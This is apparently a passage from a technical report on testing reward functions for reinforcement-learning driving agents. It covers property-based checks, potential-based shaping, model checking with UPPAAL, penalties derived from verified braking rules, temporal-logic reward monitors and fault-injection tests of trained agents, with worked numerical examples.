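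The same equation gives the collision penalty for any target crash rate. Matching even the drunk teenagers' rate of roughly one collision per 2,000 km would take about 100,000 successful crossings per crash, so the penalty would have to be around 180,000 instead of 10. Knox warns in the slides that some learning programs clip rewards to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1. Clipping would shrink this penalty to the same size as the bonus for arriving.

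Knox and colleagues also discuss a practical objection to large penalties. An agent that still crashes often may learn, correctly, that it gets more reward by not driving at all, and then it never learns to drive. They suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its full value as the agent improves. The check should then use the full value, because that value defines the task.

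### Checks that rely on judgement

*Reward shaping* means adding rewards that help the agent learn, on top of those that define the task. Knox and colleagues advise designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." Many of the rewards they reviewed instead encouraged the car to stay near the centre of the lane, overtake or avoid changing lanes. Such rewards can backfire, as when a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who behaves unpredictably.

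Their examples of shaping include rewards for increasing the distance from other vehicles. The weak form of the distance property does not push designers into this bad practice, because a reward of −100 for a crash and 0 otherwise satisfies it. A strict version would force designers to add shaping, because it would require the reward to rise with every extra metre.

Eight of the ten papers in the closer study used shaping, and none of the eight separated it from the reward that defined the task. Only Jaritz and colleagues, who trained cars for the racing game, discussed an unwanted effect of shaping. They noted that their car kept to the middle of the track instead of taking the best line.

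These habits persist. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* lists rewards for aligning with the road and steering smoothly among those in common use, and also mentions small bonuses for every step without a collision. A parked car receives such a bonus too. If the intersection reward included a bonus of more than 0.0225 per step, a car that sat still until the time limit would score higher than one that crossed safely in 4 seconds.

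To check for missing attributes, Knox and colleagues compared each reward with their own list of outcomes, including fuel use, wear, passenger experience and obeying the law. Every reward lacked at least one, though they call the exercise highly subjective. A reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs has redundant attributes, because it counts damage to the car twice.

Once a trained agent does something odd, the designer can check for loopholes more precisely by comparing the return of the observed drive with that of the same drive without the odd behaviour. If the worse drive has the higher return, the reward probably contains a loophole. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the papers, perhaps because the designers had already removed them while tuning the rewards.

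All eight groups that described their process had tuned the reward by trial and error. Knox also reports a survey in which 92% of 24 expert practitioners had done the same. A reward tuned this way with one learning algorithm may work poorly with another. Property-based tests avoid this weakness because they don't involve a learning algorithm.

### Replies and later work

Abouelazm and colleagues objected that the eight checks are manual and hard to carry out. Nobody can rule out by hand that the reward for a complex driving task encourages some unwanted behaviour. They called for automatic validation and suggested starting from programs that generate dangerous traffic situations. Their objection applies mainly to checking for loopholes. The preference and risk checks take only a few lines of arithmetic per reward, and a generator could vary trip lengths, speeds and time limits automatically.

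Another limitation is that the preference check gives only a yes or no for each pair of drives. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, a group that includes Knox, turned it into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks pairs of drives, and the score compares these rankings with the returns:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}.$$

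Here $P$ is the number of pairs in the same order, $Q$ the number in the opposite order, $X_0$ the number tied only by the reward and $Y_0$ the number tied only by the person. The score runs from −1 to 1. For arriving, parking and crashing, each of the seven failing rewards has two pairs in the same order as the person and one in the opposite order, so its score is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. The intersection reward scores 1.

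As these numbers suggest, the score does not reflect how serious a mistake is. Ranking a crash above parking counts no more than reversing two almost identical drives. The intersection reward also gets a perfect score despite its tolerance for crashes, unless the person ranks gambles too, which the definition allows. For example, the person could compare parking with a gamble that has nine arrivals for every crash.

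Two small experiments suggest that the score helps designers. In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose between finished reward functions for a simple grid task, and they chose one that trained a good agent 41% more often when they had access to the score. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, then asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. All of them saw the returns for 15 pairs of landings that an expert had ranked, and six also saw the score. Agents trained with these six practitioners' rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but its size is very uncertain because the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points.

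Even with the score, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average. The study therefore also trained reward models directly to maximise an approximation of the score. In Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing simulator, these models reproduced different driving styles more distinctly than models trained with the usual method.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, try to prevent the faults rather than find them afterwards. The designer first reduces wishes such as "drive smoothly" to basic objectives and picks measurable outcomes for each. An algorithm then uses a map of the causal links between outcomes to choose a set that takes few resources to measure and has no redundant terms. Finally, a person answers questions about pairs of invented drives, and each answer rules out some of the possible weights. If each answer halved the range of a single unknown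 ratio, such as the weight of trip time relative to collisions, 20 answers would narrow that range by a factor of about a million.

The resulting weights never contradict the person's answers, but they can still give a bad reward if the outcomes are poorly chosen. One of the paper's examples uses peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) to measure collisions. Both are also high when a car brakes hard to avoid a pedestrian, so a reward built on this measure could penalise the manoeuvre that prevents a crash.

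### Potential-based shaping

One form of shaping is safe in the sense that it does not change which policies are best. The designer chooses a *potential*, a function $\Phi$ that gives every state a number, and adds

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(\text{next state}) - \Phi(\text{state})$$

to each step's reward. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, no other reward added to individual steps can guarantee this. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the result by adding up the shaping terms over a drive. Each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the two ends:

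$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero in every state that ends an episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, so every drive from the same start gains or loses the same amount. The distance bonus from J. Wang and colleagues lacks this safeguard because it keeps adding points for as long as the car drives.

#### Safe shaping that fails the distance test

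Let the potential be the distance to the obstacle, with $\gamma = 0.99$, and compare two cars that both travel 5 m in one step:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{from 50 m:} \quad & 0.99 \times 45 - 50 = -5.45 \\ \text{from 20 m:} \quad & 0.99 \times 15 - 20 = -5.15 \end{aligned}$$

The car farther away gets the lower value. If the rest of the reward is equal for both, the total reward breaks the distance property, even though the best policies are the same as under the original reward. The distance property is therefore not necessary for good behaviour, and the reward at the start of this section shows that it isn't sufficient either.

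The opposite potential, where $\Phi$ is minus the distance, satisfies the distance property even though it assigns more value to being near the obstacle. The added term is +5.45 from 50 m and +5.15 from 20 m. But this potential breaks the speed property, because from 50 m a car that covers 5 m gets +5.45, while a slower one that covers 2 m gets +2.48.

#### When the guarantee holds

The potential must be zero at the end of an episode, a requirement that is easy to overlook. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) both state it. The three drives from the beginning of the report, which start 30 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, show what happens without it. The potential is again minus the distance, and the discount factor is 0.9.

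| Braking | Return without shaping | Potential set to zero at the end | Potential left as it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 8.0 | 38.0 | 21.8 |
| 2 m/s² | 3.1 | 33.1 | 30.2 |
| none | −82.9 | −52.9 | −52.9 |

In the third column, every return is 30 higher than without shaping, and the order stays the same. In the last column, gentle braking now has a higher return than hard braking, because the hard-braking car stops 20 m from the obstacle and keeps a large negative potential, while the gently braking car stops 5 m away.

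Muslimani and colleagues proved for endless tasks that potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of all possible drives only if they share the same distribution of starting states. A test that compares a drive that starts at 30 m with one that starts at 50 m would therefore measure differences in potential as well as differences in driving.

According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Harutyunyan and colleagues published a way in 2015 to convert any added reward into a potential-based one, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion can change the optimal policy. Knox says people often overlook that the original theorem assumes a table with a separate entry for each state. If a neural network never finds the best policy, shaping may change the policy it does learn, for better or worse.

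Keeping the shaping term in a separate function, as Knox recommends for other reasons, helps with testing because the designer can then run the distance and speed tests on the task reward alone. The shaping term needs a different test, which checks that its discounted sum over any complete drive equals $-\Phi(s_0)$. The test can generate random drives of different lengths, including some that end in a crash, and check the sum for each. In the table above, the third column would pass this test, and the last column would fail it on any drive that ended away from the obstacle.

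## Reward functions checked against, or derived from, formal models

Random drives can miss a fault that appears only after many steps. In the previous section's example, a car near an obstacle receives the same total penalty for waiting 20 steps as for crashing. If the car is equally likely to wait or drive on at each step, only about one random drive in a million waits that long.

Model checking finds this fault quickly. A model checker searches a *model* of the task, which is a set of states and the possible steps between them. Suppose the property is that a car that hasn't crashed always has a total reward above −20, the reward for a crash. The model checker goes through the totals −1, −2, −3 and so on until the property fails at −20, then prints the 20 steps that led there as a counterexample.

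Some researchers run model checkers on trained policies, as in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024). Researchers can also use formal models to check a reward function that a person designed or to generate one from a specification.

### A reward made of state machines

*MoVEMo* (Mallozzi, Pardo Jimenez and colleagues, 2018) defines the whole reward for a simulated racing car as a set of state machines. Its method has four phases: model, verify, enforce and monitor.

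In the first phase, the designer uses UPPAAL, a model checker for state machines with clocks, to draw one or more state machines for each goal. The machine for damage has two states, normal and damaged, and subtracts a fixed amount whenever the car takes damage. Other machines cover the car's position on the road, its speed, whether it is stuck, and vehicles on each side of it. Each machine gives a reward that depends on its current state, and the program combines these rewards into one number. The full model has six machines with 21 states.

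In the second phase, the designer writes the required properties in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, and UPPAAL checks them. One of the properties that Mallozzi and colleagues checked is

$$\text{AG}\big(\text{straight road} \;\text{and}\; v_{goal} - v > 10 \;\Longrightarrow\; r_{speed} < 0\big).$$

AG means "in every state of every possible run", so a car on a straight road must get a negative speed reward whenever it is more than 10 km/h below its target speed of 100 km/h.

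They say that such checks helped them fix mistakes in the reward, but they do not describe the mistakes. In an invented example, the designer sets the speed reward to 15 minus the number of km/h by which the car is too slow. At 85 km/h the reward is 0, which is not negative, so UPPAAL reports this speed as a counterexample. The designer changes the 15 to a 10, and the property holds.

In the third phase, a program translates the state machines for LARVA, a separate tool that generates a small Java program called a monitor. The monitor runs alongside the learning algorithm, reads the car's signals and issues the rewards. Nobody has to rewrite the checked reward as code by hand, which removes one source of mistakes. However, the guarantee now depends on the translation being correct, and Mallozzi and colleagues list the translation rules but do not prove them correct.

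In the fourth phase, the same monitor records which states the car visits during training. In TORCS, an open-source racing simulator, they compared their reward with an existing one that pays for speed along the track and penalises sideways motion and distance from the centre. They trained each car until it had completed 20 laps and averaged the results over 100 repetitions:

| | Existing reward, empty track | State machines, empty track | Existing reward, with opponents | State machines, with opponents |
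|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 3.4 | 2.1 | 13.1 | 12.0 |
| Episodes | 303 | 146 | 1,313 | 926 |
| In the centre of the road | 60.9% | 83.6% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Stuck | 5.3% | 4.6% | 29.7% | 37.2% |

The car with the state-machine reward learned faster but got stuck more often when there were opponents on the track. These results don't show what the model checking contributed, because the two rewards encode different goals. A fairer comparison would be between a car trained with the first draft of the state machines and one trained with the version that passed the checks.

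#### Gaps in an exhaustive check

The corrected speed reward from the invented example, 10 minus the gap, still has a serious fault, because it keeps rising as the car drives faster. At 130 km/h the gap is −30, so the car gets +40. The property still holds because it covers only cars that are too slow. Mallozzi and colleagues describe the property as covering any deviation of more than 10 km/h from the target, but the printed formula leaves out speeding.

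Another of their properties cannot fail. It is meant to ensure that the total reward is positive when an undamaged car drives in the centre of a straight road within 10 km/h of the target speed. As printed, its precondition also requires the car to be more than 10 km/h below the target speed. No car can meet both conditions, so the property would hold even if the reward were −1000 everywhere. This is probably a misprint, but it shows that a property can pass vacuously even in an exhaustive search. The designer can guard against this by using the model checker to confirm that some reachable state meets the precondition.

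The search also covers only values the model can produce. Mallozzi and colleagues gave each signal a range and a fixed step. With a step of 20 km/h, the checker would test 80 and 100 km/h but nothing in between, and the faulty reward of 15 minus the gap would pass.

Checking a comparison such as the distance property requires a further change to the model. An AG formula applies to one state at a time, so the model must contain two cars that brake equally hard at the same speed, and the formula then compares their rewards.

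### Checking the driving model first

A correct reward function can still return wrong values if the simulation gives it wrong inputs, as with the braking car that passed through the obstacle and back within a single step. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Gu, 2024) therefore uses UPPAAL to check the model of the car and its surroundings before training. The traffic scenarios come from CommonRoad, an open-source collection for testing automated driving.

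The checks answer four questions:

| Question | Method | What a bad answer means |
|---|---|---|
| How often do the controller's values differ too much from the true ones? | Random simulation | The car reads its sensors too rarely or rounds too coarsely |
| Does any drive avoid collisions and stay on the road? | Exhaustive search | Training is pointless |
| Does any such drive reach the destination? | Exhaustive search | Training is pointless |
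| Can the car stay safe whatever the other vehicles do? | Exhaustive search | The car needs other actions or more frequent decisions |

If the last answer is yes, the search also produces a *safety shield*, a list of the safe actions in each state. During training, the agent can choose only from this list.

An exhaustive search needs a limited number of states, so Gu represents decimals as whole numbers with a fixed scale (21,200 stands for 2.12). Positions between sensor readings are also approximate. A car that drives at 10 m/s and reads its sensors once a second moves 10 m between readings, so a collision in that interval may go undetected.

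To show why the model's accuracy matters, Gu deliberately reduced it in a test where a car turns left at an intersection and has to keep a safe distance from another vehicle. With one decimal place instead of four, the car came too close in some of 100 simulated drives, even with a safety shield. The same happened with four decimal places when the car read its sensors every two time units. With four decimal places and a reading every time unit, it kept a safe distance in all 100 drives.

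This last result comes from random sampling, so it has the same limits as a property-based test. If the car came too close on 3% of drives, a sample of 100 drives would still miss the problem about one time in 20. The two searches for a safe drive are exhaustive, and together they took less than three seconds. Computing the shield took about 35 seconds.

### Reward automata

Gu then combines the rewards for safety, progress and comfort in a *reward automaton*, a state machine in which each state determines how fast each reward grows or shrinks:

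| State | Safety | Progress | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Uncomfortable | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Moving away from the goal | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Too close to an obstacle | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The values are rates per unit of time. Safety has priority over progress, and progress over comfort, so a car that is too close to an obstacle and also giving an uncomfortable ride is in the last state. Nothing accumulates in that state, because otherwise the car could make up for dangerous driving with progress.

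A collision is also meant to reduce the safety reward. In the paper's text, a collision divides this reward by a large number such as 100, while in the diagram it subtracts 100. Division raises the reward if it is already negative. A car with a safety reward of −20 for dangerous driving would move to −0.2 by crashing, a gain of 19.8 points, whereas subtraction would take it to −120. Testing that a collision never raises the reward would detect the faulty division.

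The model checker can test the automaton together with the car. One group of queries checks that the automaton enters the right state, for example whenever the car gets too close. Another requires that, in the dangerous state, the weighted total of the three accumulated rewards is never positive:

$$\text{too close} \;\Longrightarrow\; w_1 R_{safety} + w_2 R_{comfort} + w_3 R_{progress} \le 0.$$

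The automaton as drawn fails this property if all three rewards start at zero. After 10 time units of normal driving, each is at 10. If the car then gets too close to an obstacle, the total is still positive for any choice of positive weights. With weights of 1, the total is 30 on entering the dangerous state and takes 30 time units there to fall to zero. Given this counterexample, a designer has to decide whether to subtract a lump sum when the car enters the dangerous state or to relax the property. Even without a change, the car has a reason to leave the state, since the total falls by 1 per time unit there and rises by 3 in normal driving.

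#### A mistake found in the weights

Gu reports a similar mistake from practice. While choosing the weights for an ordinary reward formula, Gu found with these queries that the accumulated reward for progress exceeded the punishment for unsafe situations. The queries took less than 20 seconds, and the final formula was

$$r = 10 \cdot \text{safe} + (5 + 100 \cdot \text{goal}) \cdot \text{progress} + \text{comfort},$$

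where each word stands for 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Away from the goal, every safe step earns at least 10 and every unsafe step at most 6, so the order of priorities holds for single steps.

It doesn't hold for whole drives. Reaching the goal adds 100 points and each unsafe step loses 10, so a car that can reach its destination only by driving too close to another vehicle for nine steps still gains by doing so. The formula also has no separate penalty for a collision, which loses 10 points per step, just like driving too close. This is harmless with a safety shield, which rules out collisions, but a designer who reused the formula without a shield would have to add a collision penalty.

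#### Training results

Gu trained the car on the intersection task with and without a shield:

| Reward | Safety shield | Learning episodes | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton | Yes | 20 | 15.1 s |
| Formula | Yes | 20 | 16.0 s |
| Automaton | No | 20 | 15.1 s |
| Formula | No | 500 | 310.8 s |

The choice of reward made almost no difference with a shield, but without one, training with the automaton took a twentieth of the time because it needed far fewer episodes. The experiment covers one scenario, and Gu doesn't report the trained cars' collision or arrival rates, so the results provide little evidence of which reward trains cars to drive better.

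The exhaustive searches would take much longer for longer drives. In earlier experiments with the same platform, the time to compute a shield rose exponentially with the maximum length of the drive. A designer can shorten the search by having the car make decisions less often, but then the car has fewer chances to react.

### A penalty derived from a verified braking rule

In *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Qian and Mitsch (2023) generate part of the reward from a *hybrid-systems model* instead of checking a finished reward. Such a model combines continuous motion with decisions at separate moments. Theirs, adapted from a model of a train protection system, describes a vehicle that must slow down before a lower speed limit begins.

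At every decision, the vehicle may choose any acceleration between −B and A, as long as it doesn't speed up when it is already over the current limit. If the lower limit is too close, it must brake as hard as it can. "Too close" means that the remaining distance is at most

$$S = \frac{v^2 - d^2}{2B} + \left(\frac{A}{B} + 1\right)\left(\frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2 + v\varepsilon\right),$$

where $v$ is the current speed, $d$ is the lower limit and $\varepsilon$ is the longest time between two decisions. The first term is the distance needed to brake from $v$ to $d$. The rest allows for the worst case, in which the vehicle accelerates fully until its next decision and only then starts to brake.

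In the driving simulator that Qian and Mitsch used, A and B are both 3 m/s² and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 seconds. For a car driving at 80 km/h towards a 40 km/h zone, S is 61.7 + 4.5 = 66.2 m.

A proof shows that a vehicle following these rules stays within the limits. It covers all real-valued speeds and positions, so it needs no grid. A method called ModelPlex then turns the model into a formula that tests whether a given acceleration follows the rules. The difficult reasoning is done once, before training, so each test during training takes only simple arithmetic.

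#### From a rule to a number

The formula is either true or false, but a learning algorithm benefits from knowing how badly an action breaks the rules. Qian and Mitsch therefore replace each comparison with a difference, so "the remaining distance is greater than S" becomes the remaining distance minus S. They replace "and" with the minimum of the two values and "or" with the maximum. If a rule requires full braking, the value for any other acceleration is the negative of its distance from −B. The result is positive if the action follows the rules and negative if it breaks them.

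Suppose the car drives at 80 km/h and is 60 m from the 40 km/h zone, so it must brake fully:

| Acceleration | Value |
|---|---|
| −3 m/s² | +6.2 |
| −2 m/s² | −1 |
| 0 | −3 |
| +3 m/s² | −6 |

The values fall as the car brakes less, as they should. Qian and Mitsch add only the negative values to the rest of the reward. If positive values counted too, the agent could earn reward by staying unnecessarily far from the limit.

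However, the values mix different units. At 66 m from the zone, the car is 0.2 m past the point where it must brake. If it coasts, its action is 0.2 m away from satisfying one rule and 3 m/s² away from satisfying another. The maximum takes the value closer to zero, so the penalty is only 0.2. If distances were in kilometres, the penalty would be 0.0002.

To correct such imbalances, Qian and Mitsch rescale the values without changing their sign. One option is to cube negative values, which turns −3 into −27 but also turns −0.2 into −0.008, so small violations are barely penalized. For speeding, they instead take the cube root of violations smaller than 1, which turns −0.2 into about −0.58. The proof doesn't help with choosing a function, so the designer still has to weigh safety against the other goals.

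#### Results in the simulator

The simulated road has successive speed limits of 50, 80, 40 and 50 km/h. Qian and Mitsch took the simulation's standard reward, which penalises slow driving, energy use, jerk and speeding, and replaced the speeding penalty with the generated one. Training levelled off after about 1,250 epochs, compared with 3,000 for the standard reward. However, they trained the standard agent with a learning rate ten times as high, so the new penalty may not explain the difference.

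Some of the trained cars stayed below every limit and left a larger margin than the standard car. Others still drove too fast as they approached a lower limit. The proof covers cars that follow the rules, so these failures don't contradict it. The reward penalizes breaking the rules but doesn't prevent it, so a car may still break them if it gains enough reward elsewhere. Qian and Mitsch suggest adding a shield that blocks forbidden actions.

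They also ran a version with a deliberately unusual goal, in which the car has to meet each speed limit by the end of its zone rather than from the start. The only change was to replace the next limit in the formula with the current one. A car at 80 km/h then has to brake only in the last 4.5 m before the 40 km/h zone instead of the last 66 m. With extra weight on speed, the trained car reached 80 km/h at the end of the 80 zone and entered the 40 zone too fast. If a designer made the same substitution by accident, the car would behave similarly and the proof would still be valid.

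The proof also assumes that the brakes deliver 3 m/s². If they deliver only 2.5 m/s², a car that starts braking 66.2 m from the zone will enter it at about 46 km/h.

### Graded rewards from temporal logic

Temporal logic can also describe what the agent should achieve over a whole drive, such as always keeping clear of the obstacle and eventually slowing down. In ordinary temporal logic, a formula is either true or false, so a reward based on it often stays at 0 until the agent has finished the task. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a version in which every formula has a value between 0 and 1.

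The designer first gives each basic condition a graded value. The value of a larger formula then follows from a few rules:

- "Not" subtracts the value from 1.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" the larger.
- "Always" takes the lowest value over the drive so far.
- "Eventually" takes the highest value over the drive so far.

A program builds a monitor from the formula. The monitor stores the lowest and highest values so far and, after every step, gives the agent the formula's current value multiplied by a weight.

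#### One formula by hand

Take the car that starts 30 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². Let "clear" be the distance divided by 10 m, but at most 1, and let "slow" be 1 minus the speed divided by 10 m/s. The formula is "always clear and eventually slow", or in symbols

$$G(\text{clear}) \wedge F(\text{slow}).$$

| Second | Distance | Speed | Lowest "clear" so far | Highest "slow" so far | Reward |
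|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 m | 8 m/s | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 14 m | 6 m/s | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 9 m | 4 m/s | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 6 m | 2 m/s | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 5 m | 0 m/s | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The reward rises at first because the car slows down, and falls at the end because the car gets close to the obstacle. If "clear" meant at least 5 m away and "slow" meant stopped, the rewards would be 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the agent would learn nothing from the first four seconds.

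Adalat and Belardinelli prove that the monitor's output at each step equals the value of the formula for the drive so far. But the agent maximises the sum of these outputs, which can rank drives differently from the formula's final value. If the car brakes at 5 m/s², it stops after two seconds, 20 m from the obstacle, with rewards of 0.5 and 1. The formula's final value is 1 for this drive and 0.5 for the gentler one, but the rewards sum to 1.5 for hard braking and 2.3 for gentle braking because the gentler drive lasts longer.

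A penalty for each step can correct this. With −1 per step, hard braking gets −0.5 and gentle braking −2.7. Adalat and Belardinelli include such a penalty in eight of their 12 test tasks.

#### Rules the agent may not break

Some formulas describe pure safety requirements, such as never running a red light. If the agent violates one, the monitor replaces all rewards for the rest of the episode with a fixed number that is zero or negative, so the agent can't make up for the violation later.

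The fixed number has to be lower than anything the agent could get by continuing safely. If it were 0, an agent that loses 1 point per step while far from its goal could stop losing points by breaking the safety rule. A property-based test could check for this by generating random drives and comparing each one with a copy that contains a violation.

#### Results on 12 tasks

Adalat and Belardinelli compared the graded monitors with true-or-false monitors and with the tasks' usual hand-written rewards. They measured task completion, a score from 0 to 100% that the agent did not receive, and averaged it over training. The graded monitors did better than the true-or-false monitors in 11 of the 12 tasks, but the hand-written rewards did best in nine.

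| Task | Hand-written | True or false | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part pendulum) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Mountain Car (build up momentum to climb a hill) | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Cartpole (balance a pole on a cart) | 44.7% | 30.9% | 33.3% |
| Island Navigation (reach a goal without entering water) | 96.8% | 76.4% | 76.7% |

The large difference on Acrobot is not entirely due to the graded values, because the graded version also has a separate reward for speed and a higher weight for reaching the goal.

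On Island Navigation, the weights may explain the low scores. The specification gives 100 points for never having entered the water, 50 for having reached the goal, and −1 per step. An agent that stays on land without reaching the goal therefore gets 99 points per step. If the episode ends at the goal, reaching it gives 149 points once. With the discount factor of 0.9 used in training, staying on land and away from the goal for a long time is worth about 990 points. A parked car that collects a bonus for every step without a collision benefits in the same way, and the preference check from the previous section would reveal the problem.

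The graded conditions can also contain mistakes. For Cartpole, one condition measures how close the cart is to a goal at position 2 by dividing its position by 2. At position 2.3, the printed formula gives 1.15, which exceeds the permitted maximum of 1 and is higher than the score for a cart at the goal. Two short random tests would catch this, one checking that values stay within the permitted range and one checking that being closer to the goal never lowers the score. The proof that the monitor matches the formula doesn't cover such mistakes because it takes the values of the conditions as given.

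### Coverage and cost compared with random testing

An exhaustive check removes the uncertainty of random sampling, but only for the model it searches:

| Method | What the guarantee covers | What the designer has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | No guarantee beyond the inputs drawn | Properties and a generator |
| Checked state machines | Every combination of the modelled signal values | The reward as state machines, a range and step for each signal, and properties |
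| Checked reward automaton | Every state of a simplified car and traffic scenario | The scenario, its time steps and precision, the automaton and properties |
| Penalty from a hybrid-systems model | Any car that follows the verified rules, if it moves as the model assumes | A model with a proof, the link between its variables and the simulator, and the scaling |
| Monitor from temporal logic | Agreement between each reward and the formula | The formula, graded conditions and weights |

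The braking car shows how the choice of model affects coverage. One of the faults considered earlier affects only cars in the last 0.1 before the obstacle, so a random test sometimes misses it. In a model with whole-number positions and speeds, the distance property involves only 19,712 comparisons, and a computer can check them all in an instant. But none of the positions lies in the faulty strip, so the exhaustive check never finds the fault. A step of 0.05 would reveal the fault but increase the number of comparisons to about 127 million. A more realistic task has many more variables, and each one multiplies the number again.

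Proofs avoid this problem because they treat positions and speeds as real numbers. They mainly require human effort, since somebody has to write the model and know how to prove statements about it. Qian and Mitsch reduced this effort by adapting an existing model. Gu's platform hides part of it by letting users set up a scenario in Python. None of the four projects reports how long the modelling took, so it is hard to judge when modelling is worth the effort. The generators for the braking car, by comparison, took only a few lines of code.

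A designer who does build a model can use random tests to check what its guarantee doesn't cover. If the model checker works on state machines but the agent gets its rewards from a Java program, a test can send the same random signals to the state machines and the program and compare the results. A test can also compare the car's motion in the model with its motion in the simulator. These tests need no new oracle because the checked model already provides the expected answer.

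## Faults that show only during or after training

The braking car's published reward satisfies the distance and speed properties, yet a car trained with it can still learn to crash. Suppose the car starts at position 0 with speed 10 and the developer sets the discount factor to 0.05. Coasting into the obstacle returns −0.001 − 0.05 × 100 ≈ −5.0. Stopping with the smallest penalty, by braking at 5 and then at 10, returns −5 − 0.05 × 10 = −5.5. Crashing has the higher return, even though the reward function is correct, because the discount factor gives later rewards too little weight.

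A learning program can also contain bugs, receive the wrong numbers or stop training too early. Tests of the reward function cannot reveal these faults, so researchers also test training runs and trained agents.

### Faults that developers reported

In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) collected real faults from developers' reports. They took 1,120 issues, code changes and fixes from 43 GitHub projects that use Stable-Baselines3, a popular library of learning algorithms, and 1,667 posts with code from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites. Two people classified each item and discarded the irrelevant ones. Their agreement was 0.55 before discussion and 0.93 afterwards, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The final list has 48 fault types in eight groups.

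One group concerns the reward. The right-hand column below is not from the paper but follows from the tests in earlier sections.

| Reward fault | Can a test before training find it? |
|---|---|
| Poorly chosen reward, for example badly weighted terms | Sometimes, if it reverses a ranking that the designer has written down |
| Reward given too rarely | Not with the distance and speed properties, which allow equal rewards |
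| Reward not defined for all behaviour | Yes, if the generator covers the missing cases |
| Shaping potential not zero at the end | Yes, by adding up the shaping terms over whole drives |
| Missing or unnecessary rescaling | No, because multiplying every reward by a positive number changes no comparison |
| Reward wrapper added after the program rescales the observations | Only if the test runs the wrapped code |
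| Unsuitable discount factor | Only by comparing returns |

Clipping, unlike rescaling, can break a strict property. If a program clips the braking car's rewards to between −1 and 1, a crash and braking at 10 both earn −1. The distance property still holds, but the strict crash property fails. A test on the original function would miss this, so the developer should test the reward that the learning program receives.

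Another group of faults lies in the environment, the simulated task around the agent. These include wrong signals for the end of an episode, an awkward set of available actions, and states that omit something important. If the braking car's state left out speed, for example, the agent could not tell a car that needs to brake from one standing still.

### How well tests of trained agents find faults

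To measure this, Thomas and colleagues turned the list into 15 kinds of deliberate change and implemented eight. Only one of the eight, a change to the discount factor, comes from the reward group. The other seven alter training settings, such as the number of episodes or the amount of exploration. They left out making rewards sparse and changing their scale, and none of the 15 changes imitates an environment fault. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well such tests detect a wrong reward formula.

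A test here is a starting situation, such as the position and angle of a pole that the agent has to balance. Thomas and colleagues trained ten agents without the change and ten with it, paired by random seed, and counted each agent's successes and failures on the test starts. The tests detected the fault if the faulty agent did significantly worse than its partner. They left out changes that even the training starts couldn't reveal and changes that made the agent fail almost everywhere.

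They compared two sets of starts. For the easy set, they drew 200 random starts and kept the 50 on which the sound agent had the largest safety margin. For the hard set, a neural network learned from training which starts led to failure and picked the 100 most promising ones. The table gives the average share of agent pairs in which the tests detected the fault:

| Task | Learning algorithm | All changes, easy starts | All changes, hard starts | Discount factor, easy | Discount factor, hard |
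|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | DQN | 66% | 71% | 40% | 44% |
| Balancing a pole | PPO | 45% | 55% | 40% | 50% |
| Landing a spacecraft | DQN | 31% | 77% | 67% | 70% |
| Landing a spacecraft | PPO | 8% | 73% | 10% | 67% |
| Parking a car | SAC | 20% | 95% | 80% | 100% |
| Parking a car | TQC | 3% | 53% | 10% | 60% |
| Controlling a humanoid robot | SAC | 0% | 17% | – | – |
| Controlling a humanoid robot | TQC | 5% | 10% | 10% | 20% |

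In the parking task, a developer who tried only easy starts would have missed most of the faults, so the choice of inputs matters a great deal, as it does with the generators for reward tests. On the humanoid robot, even testing from hard starts missed most faults.

The method also needs a sound agent for comparison. A designer with a newly written reward doesn't have one and can only count failures and decide how many are too many. That count should use a measure of success that is independent of the reward, such as whether the car stopped before the obstacle, because a faulty reward can give high scores to an agent that drives badly.

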